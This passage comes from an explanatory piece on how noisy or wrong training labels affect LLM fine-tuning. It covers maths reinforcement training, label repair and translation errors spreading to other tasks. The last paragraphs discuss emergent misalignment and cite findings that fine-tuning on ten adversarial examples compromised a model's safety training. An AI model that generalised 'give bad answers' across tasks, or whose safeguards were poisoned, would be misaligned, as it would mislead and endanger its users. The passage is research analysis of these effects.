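Before training, the model scored 24.8 in maths and 27.7 in the other subjects. With 90% inactive noise, only 80 of the 800 problems had a correct answer, but the model still improved a great deal because the other 720 mostly wasted computing time. With 90% active noise, the model was worse than before training.

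The early stage of training resembled BERT's settling phase. The model's accuracy at first rose about equally on problems with correct and wrong recorded answers, then fell behind on the second group. Yang and colleagues used this to repair the labels. They replace a problem's recorded answer with the model's most common answer if that answer has become more frequent during training and has remained the most common. At 50% noise, this raised the maths average from 35.5 to 41.9 with active errors and from 36.1 to 44.9 with inactive ones.

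Under active noise, a standard filter for noisy labels, which keeps only low-loss examples, lowered the maths average from 35.5 to 18.1. The filter works in classification with random errors, but in this kind of training a low loss often means that the attempts at a problem were all correct or all wrong, so the filter selected problems from which the model could learn little.

### Flaws that spread to other tasks

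At a 50% noise rate, active noise lowered the maths average by only 0.6 points compared with inactive noise, but it lowered the average in other subjects by 8.1 points. The model had trained only on maths problems, so rewards for wrong maths answers seem to have weakened its performance in other subjects. However, each result probably comes from a single run, and some of the loss could come from changes in how the model presents its answers.

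Zhu and colleagues' literal translations spread in a similar way. The flawed targets were all in German, but the model also translated Chinese into English word by word. It had learned a general rule of translating literally, which fitted the German examples, and nothing in the data limited that rule to German. Random errors contain no such rule for a model to learn and apply to other tasks.

In emergent misalignment, a more serious form of spread, training on wrong answers in a narrow field changes a model's behaviour on unrelated requests. The same reasoning may explain this. If every answer in one field is bad in the same way, "give bad answers" fits the data as well as "give bad answers in this field". The maths and translation experiments can't confirm this explanation, because they measured skill and not harmful or deceptive behaviour. To test it, researchers would need to vary the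 share of wrong answers, compare consistent errors with the same number of random ones, and put the same examples in the prompt of a copy of the model that hasn't been fine-tuned on them.

When someone chooses wrong examples to do harm, the number of examples may also matter more than their share of the training data. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites work by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on as few as ten adversarial examples compromised a model's safety training.
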